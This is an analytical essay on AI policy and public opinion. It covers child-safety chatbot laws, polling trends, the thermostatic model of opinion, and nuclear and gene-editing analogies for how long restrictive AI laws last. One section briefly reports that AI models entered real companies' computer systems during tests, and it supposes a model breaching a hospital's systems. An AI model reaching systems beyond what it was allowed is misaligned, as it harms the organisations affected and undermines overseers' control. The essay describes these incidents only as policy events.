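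On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might unintentionally stop children from using companion chatbots at all. Two deaths and a sympathetic legislature thus led to warnings and safety procedures, but not to a rule that would have taken a product away from many of its users.

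The companies changed more than the law required. About two weeks after Newsom's decision, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. SB 243 took effect only that month, so it couldn't apply to the earlier deaths. Lawsuits under older law and the resulting bad publicity seem to have put more pressure on Character.AI than the new law did.

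The effect of the deaths on public opinion is unclear. The Institute for Family Studies found that a large majority supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, but that finding comes from a single survey taken afterwards, so it can't show whether support had risen. People probably already believed before the lawsuits that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child's suicide.

### AI models in other companies' systems

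Starting in late July 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. These incidents fit the fear that AI might do things its makers didn't intend, but they produced no victim most people could name.

Navigator Research asked the same question before and after the disclosures and found that support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be at least four points, so support probably rose, but perhaps by only a point or two.

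Priorities changed more, mostly after August. The share who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

That timing fits the disclosures, but it also fits the election campaign, which included advertisements about technology companies and local votes on data centres. Anyone could have seen the news about the tests, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Some of the rise in support for regulation may also have come before the first disclosure. In the Annenberg panel, the share who thought government had done too little had already risen by about three points between early spring and early summer.

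A pollster could better identify the cause by comparing people interviewed just before an announcement with people interviewed just after it, in the same survey. A pollster could also reinterview a panel and ask who had heard of the incidents, though people who follow AI news may already have been changing their minds for other reasons. Navigator's surveys are too far apart for the first method, and its published results don't include a question about the incidents.

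Two other autumn polls found similar concern, but neither has an earlier result to compare with, so they can't show whether concern changed. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's late September poll, eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. In October, Navigator asked people to pick their two greatest worries about AI. Safety and security, including cyberattacks and threats to humanity, came first with 44%, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each.

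Not every poll found that AI had become a priority. Gold reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about. The sponsor was an organisation that Alex Bores founded after his defeat, so it had no interest in making AI look unimportant.

Four months after the first disclosure, Congress hadn't passed a law in response. That isn't especially slow compared with the earlier drug laws, and members spent much of this autumn campaigning.

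### ChatGPT, an event without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody had to be harmed for politicians to notice it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
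| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, three times the rise Navigator found among the public in 2026, and the gap between the parties halved. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but they think further advances in AI could bring more jumps of this size. Such jumps seem less likely now, because many more people already want regulation and party leaders have begun to take positions on it.

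It is easier for officials to favour regulation in general when they don't expect to write it, and more than half of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. In addition, 52% felt too poorly informed to make any.

The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, while states introduced 191 and enacted 14. Most of the state laws dealt with a particular use, such as facial recognition by police or fake videos of candidates. Congress passed no general AI law.

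The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. The EU signed the Act in June 2024, about 18 and a half months after the release.

### Narrow harms and broad risks

The conditions that seemed to matter in earlier disasters can be applied to these cases too, with the same need for judgement:

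| Condition | School images, US | Grok, EU | Chatbot deaths, California | Models in companies' systems, US | ChatGPT, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims whom people don't blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Clear culprit | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule already drafted | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agency able to enforce it | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Divided or weakened industry | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
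| No partisan split | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Time to a binding rule | 19½ months | 6 months | 19½ months | None after 4 months | No general federal law |

In the United States, harms to identifiable children have led to laws more readily than broad risks. A girl or her mother can tell a committee exactly what happened, and few politicians want to argue against them, while someone worried about losing control of AI has to describe something that hasn't happened yet.

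But the laws were also easier to pass because they required less of companies. Removing an image within 48 hours costs a platform much less than waiting for permission to release a model would cost a developer. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the narrowness of the harm and how much from the lighter requirements. California offers a rough way to separate the two, because AB 1064 dealt with the same harm as SB 243 but required more of companies, and it failed.

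Broad risks can also lead to law if the law requires less. Two weeks before signing SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, which no disaster had prompted. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In Europe, the rules added after ChatGPT took slightly less time than the Take It Down Act, though they dealt with much broader risks. In both European cases, lawmakers were already working on a bill.

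The lack of an agency to enforce them may be a greater obstacle for broad rules than for narrow ones. The FTC could take on image removal alongside its existing work, but no US agency has the power to approve AI models before release. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Even after an alarming incident, supporters of licensing would have to argue for a regulator as well as for licensing itself.

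The pattern could change if a broad risk harmed people the public could see. If a model got into a hospital's computers during a test and patients died, their families could testify as Berry and Garcia did, and the companies would find it much harder to call the danger speculative. Congress might still choose a narrow response, such as banning internet connections during tests, because that would address the accident at little cost to the industry.

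## Whether restrictive rules last once they are passed

If Congress passed a strict AI law next year, the share of people asking for more AI regulation would probably fall. This could easily happen without the public changing its mind, because people who have got what they asked for have less reason to keep asking. Opponents of the law would probably still cite the fall as proof that the public had changed its mind.

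### The thermostat model

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, put this into an equation:

R = P* − P

The public's demand for more of a policy (R) is the gap between the level it prefers (P*) and the level it already has (P). When government supplies more of the policy, the gap narrows and demand falls. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response, because a thermostat similarly shuts off the heat once the room reaches the chosen temperature.

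Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100. The public prefers 70 and the existing rules stand at 30, so demand for more is 40. Congress then passes a law that raises strictness to 60, and demand drops to 10. But a drop to 10 could also mean that the public had cooled on regulation:

| Situation | Preferred level | Existing level | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 70 | 30 | 40 |
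| Law passes, preferences unchanged | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No law, public cools on regulation | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Law passes, public cools on regulation | 40 | 60 | −20 |

Even if a majority of voters say that government has gone too far, they may not want repeal. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 20 prefer a regulation level of 20, 30 prefer 50 and 50 prefer 90. When the level is 30, 80 of them say there is too little regulation. After a law raises it to 60, 50 still say there is too little and 50 say there is too much. But the 30 voters who prefer 50 are only 10 points from what they want, and repeal would return the level to 30, which is 20 points away. If people choose whichever option is closer to their own view, 80 of the 100 would vote to keep the law.

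Polls usually ask whether government should regulate AI more. After a law passes, people could answer no because they are satisfied with the law or because they are disillusioned with it. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether to keep, strengthen or repeal the law.

### When the model holds

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured demand for spending as the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much". Each 1% real increase in the money Congress approved for defence reduced demand for defence spending by about 2.7 points, after controlling for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. The response to social spending was far weaker, about 0.18 points per 1%, and people mostly reacted to total social spending rather than to the budgets of particular programmes. He found no reliable response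 to spending on crime, foreign aid or space.

People reacted to decisions to spend money rather than to the later spending. They probably learned of those decisions from the news. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes Wlezien and Stuart Soroka's study of four decades of newspaper and television coverage. On defence, welfare and health, coverage followed policy and opinion followed coverage, but they didn't find this pattern for education or the environment. If AI resembles defence, demand for regulation could fall as soon as a president signs a bill, perhaps years before companies have to obey it. Opponents could then try to delay the law while most people thought the matter was settled.

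*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) argues that most people don't follow policy in any detail and instead infer it from which party holds the White House. On 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion moved away from the president's side, although only about half of those movements were statistically significant. Business regulation was one of the 20. There was no such pattern on ten issues where the parties had no lasting disagreement, including science and technology.

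If that is right, demand for AI regulation could fall under a Democratic president who had done nothing about AI, and rise under a Republican one. But Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, found that Americans responded to actual changes in total social spending as well as to the president's party.

AI regulation falls between these types of issue. Business regulation divides the parties, but neither party has a settled reputation on AI. Navigator Research found that support for regulation rose during 2026, under a president who promotes AI. The model predicts such a rise, but a year of AI incidents and campaign advertisements would also be expected to produce one.

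A law could also fail to reduce demand because the public doesn't notice it working. Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* includes most government regulation among the areas where people find it hard to detect results. If a mandatory test kept a dangerous model off the market, the public would see nothing happen.

### What keeps a law in place

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows major American reforms after they passed, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and changes to farm subsidies. The reforms that lasted replaced the old arrangement of interests around a policy with a new one. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that durable laws create groups with a stake in keeping them, encourage companies and consumers to make investments that are hard to undo, and divide or weaken opponents.

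Some parts of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, lasted longer than others. Congress later dropped the penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs, but it kept the ban on charging sick people more. Patashnik notes that people liked the ban from the start, but he gives polls taken when a law passes little weight in predicting whether it will last. On most subjects, people know too little about a law until they have lived with it, while interest groups already know what it will cost them.

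New federal programmes are most at risk in their first ten years. Patashnik cites research finding that a new programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. If that chance is the same every year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes will have ended or changed substantially within a decade. Laws passed with votes from only one party are more likely to be repealed than laws with support from both.

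An AI licensing law looks vulnerable by these standards because it would spread its benefits thinly and impose large, immediate costs on a few organised groups, a combination Patashnik warns about. Its strongest defenders might be people who earned a living from it, such as the new agency's staff and firms paid to test models. Large developers might also come to support it once they had paid for compliance departments that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Support from these groups would help the law survive, but not necessarily in a form that made anyone safer.

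In *How long do policy changes matter*, Zach Freitas-Groff finds that passing a policy has a lasting effect. He tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Whether a measure barely passes or barely fails is almost random, so comparing the two groups helps isolate the effect of passage. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

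He found no evidence that policies create their own support. They lasted mainly because people stopped thinking about them after the vote. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) combines both explanations, arguing that laws often pass while the media and activists are paying attention, and that organised groups then defend them while the public tends to treat them as permanent.

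Supporters of an AI law should give some group a reason to defend it if Patashnik is right, but should mostly hope it fades from public attention if Freitas-Groff is right. Freitas-Groff counted whether a policy, or some version of it, was still in force, which is weak evidence of how well it was enforced. He also found that policies were less likely to last when they had received heavy news coverage or directly affected many people, and that measures that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Patashnik's account is probably the better guide to strict AI laws, which the industry would keep fighting, and Freitas-Groff's to modest ones.

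### Nuclear power after 2022

Nuclear power is a good test of whether restrictive rules last because restricting it suddenly became more expensive. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it cut gas supplies to Europe, and energy prices soared.

Germany was due to close its last three reactors at the end of 2022, under the timetable it had adopted after Fukushima. In an August 2022 poll for the broadcaster ARD, only 15% wanted to keep to that date, while 41% wanted the reactors to run for a few more months and another 41% wanted to use them for longer than that. The government allowed three and a half extra months. When the reactors closed in April 2023, 59% told ARD's pollsters that closing them was wrong and 34% that it was right.

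Opinion had therefore moved well ahead of policy, which hardly changed. The far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement rejected any return, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026). Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reports that experts called for a new direction in German energy policy that November. Even if opponents of the phase-out win the argument, there may be no reactor to switch on. The operators had a long time to prepare for the phase-out, since Gerhard Schröder's government agreed the first exit plan with them in June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat. "Nieodwracalna"* (2026). They had stopped training staff for the long term, accepted about €2.4 billion in compensation and begun dismantling plants. These steps fit Patashnik's idea of hard-to-reverse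 investment, although much of the investment went into demolition.

Belgium changed course faster. A 2003 law would have closed all seven of its reactors by 2025. About three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the newest two for another ten years. The decision came so soon that the crisis probably changed politicians' and voters' minds at the same time. The owner, Engie, had been planning for closure. It agreed only after the state took a half share in the two reactors and took over liability for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion from Engie. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The other five reactors had shut by the end of that year.

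Italy's government has moved to loosen restrictions on nuclear power without clear public demand for it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in June 2011, when 94% of those voting rejected plans for new reactors. In June 2021 the polling firm SWG found only about a third in favour of reconsidering. Polls since the energy crisis have generally shown more support, but results vary with the pollster and whether the question mentions new kinds of reactor. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill that would let it write rules for building them. Opponents could try to force another referendum if the bill becomes law.

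American opinion shifted more gradually. Gallup found 44% in favour of nuclear energy in 2016, 51% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. Wisconsin and Kentucky lifted their restrictions on new plants in 2016 and 2017, when national support was near its lowest. Congress acted after support had risen, passing a law in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing, with only two senators against. In 2025, federal regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to operate again, three years after it shut. The owner could apply to restart the plant because the reactor hadn't been dismantled.

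In terms of the thermostat model, the public's preferred level of restriction fell because restriction became more expensive. This was a real change of mind, unlike in the earlier example, where the public was satisfied. Something similar could happen to an AI law if people blamed it for a visible loss, such as Americans being unable to use a much better medical system sold by a foreign company. But the loss from delaying a new product is harder to notice than an electricity bill.

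The German case, however, is weak evidence that AI restrictions would last. A dismantled reactor stays closed even if voters change their minds, but a blocked AI model is a set of files that its developer could release the day after a repeal. A moratorium on data centres is almost as easy to undo, unless developers have sold the land or built elsewhere. Bans on AI would therefore need political support for longer than the German phase-out did.

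### Gene-edited crops in Europe

Europe's limits on genetically modified crops have outlasted the food scares of the 1990s by decades. When the European Union resumed approvals in 2004, it did so under strict rules on safety assessment, labelling and tracing. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to ban the growing of EU-approved crops, and more than half of the governments have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

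Public worry seems to have faded in the meantime. In a 2010 survey for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% of people in the EU said they were worried about genetically modified organisms in food or drink. In its 2019 survey, 27% picked genetically modified ingredients when choosing up to five concerns from a list. The questions are too different to show how much opinion changed, because choosing from a list tends to produce lower figures. Still, most people in 2019 did not pick modified food as one of their main concerns.

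Gene editing usually makes small changes to a plant's own DNA, while older methods of genetic modification typically add genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing restrictions on genetically modified plants also covered gene-edited ones. Plant breeders and many scientists objected, and in July 2023 the European Commission proposed lighter rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reached a deal in December 2025. The deal exempts plants from most of the old requirements, including food labels, if conventional breeding could also have produced the changes. The requirements still apply to plants with genes from unrelated species.

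The public does not seem to have demanded this. In the 2019 survey, only 21% had heard of gene editing in food, and 4% counted it among their concerns. Most people had no view for politicians to follow, so the decision was left to those who did, including organic farmers. They had built a market on being free of modified crops, and the deal still bars gene-edited plants from organic farming. That concession fits Patashnik's account of groups that defend a rule because they have come to depend on it.

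European lawmakers could also exempt the new technology without repealing the old rules. An AI law might similarly stay in force while new models fell outside it. If it covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, developers could move to methods that needed less.

### Duties that never began

Lawmakers have already delayed or rewritten two of the best-known AI laws before their main requirements took effect. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of similar systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

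| Rule | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed to 30 June 2026, then replaced by a narrower law starting in January 2027 |

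The EU made its change in the Digital Omnibus, the same package that banned nudification apps. The package came into force six days before the first postponed duties would have applied. There were practical reasons for a delay, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready and several governments were late in setting up their enforcement authorities. Large European companies had also been lobbying for a pause since the previous summer, and civil society groups had lobbied against one.

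Europeans hadn't turned against AI regulation. In a 2024 survey for the Commission, 84% said AI at work needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and ensure transparency. But that doesn't show they objected to waiting another 16 months for the rules, or knew they would have to. The nudification ban was far easier to understand than the delay, and it gave politicians something popular to announce. A voter who casually followed news of the Omnibus could reasonably have concluded that Europe was getting stricter about AI. If so, under the thermostatic model of public opinion, demand for more regulation would have fallen just as lawmakers were postponing some of it.

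Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law when he signed it in May 2024, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025, at a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget, they delayed the law. The replacement they passed in May 2026 dropped the duty of care. It relies mostly on telling people when an automated system has helped make an important decision about them, and on letting them correct errors and ask for a human to review the result. Businesses, consumer groups and the governor's office did most of the arguing, and there is little sign that ordinary voters took part.

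Both laws lacked the protection that Patashnik describes, because nobody had yet gained anything from them. No rejected job applicant had used the Colorado law to challenge a decision. Companies that had prepared early might have wanted their competitors to bear the same costs, but most companies had more to gain from waiting. But the Omnibus largely left alone two parts of the EU's law that were already in force: the original bans, which had applied since February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since that August. A long preparation period makes a law easier to pass, but gives opponents time to attack it before anyone benefits from it.

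### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as part of a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision could no longer pass, and even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it.

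Republican leaders tried again in autumn 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. According to Schneier on Security, the executive order Trump signed that December told his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold some federal funds from them. The order also criticised Colorado's law by name. But a president can't cancel a state law by himself, and New York's governor signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act about a week later.

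As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, so they remain in force unless a state changes them or a court blocks them, as one did with Minnesota's nudification ban. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have discouraged some states from passing laws, but that effect would be hard to detect.

Polls suggest an override was unpopular. In their January 2026 survey, Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. Trump voters in Republican states disliked candidates who backed an override, but Republican voters in Democratic states liked Republican candidates who backed one, perhaps because it would cancel Democratic laws.

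Calcalist's *Trump's AI embrace faces backlash from his own base* reports another January poll, in which 78% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said AI should be regulated. The Republican governors of Arkansas and Utah, like Florida's, were calling for protections or defending their states' right to regulate. But both surveys came six months after the Senate vote, so they can't show what senators were thinking when they voted.

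Most voters don't seem to have followed the fight closely, and few told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in spring 2026 that the states should take the lead. That is compatible with the 62%, because people can want states to be free to act without wanting them in charge. But the responses show little sign of public anger at the president's recent attempt to take that freedom away. Under the thermostat model, demand for regulation should also have jumped after the order if people had seen it as a large cut, but it didn't.

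The states had more than public opinion on their side when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and child safety groups campaigned against it. The governors and attorneys general had powers to lose, staff to make their case and easy access to their own senators, and they were asking Congress only to leave the states alone. People who might one day be refused a loan by an AI system had none of these advantages when Colorado's legislators met to rewrite the state's AI law.
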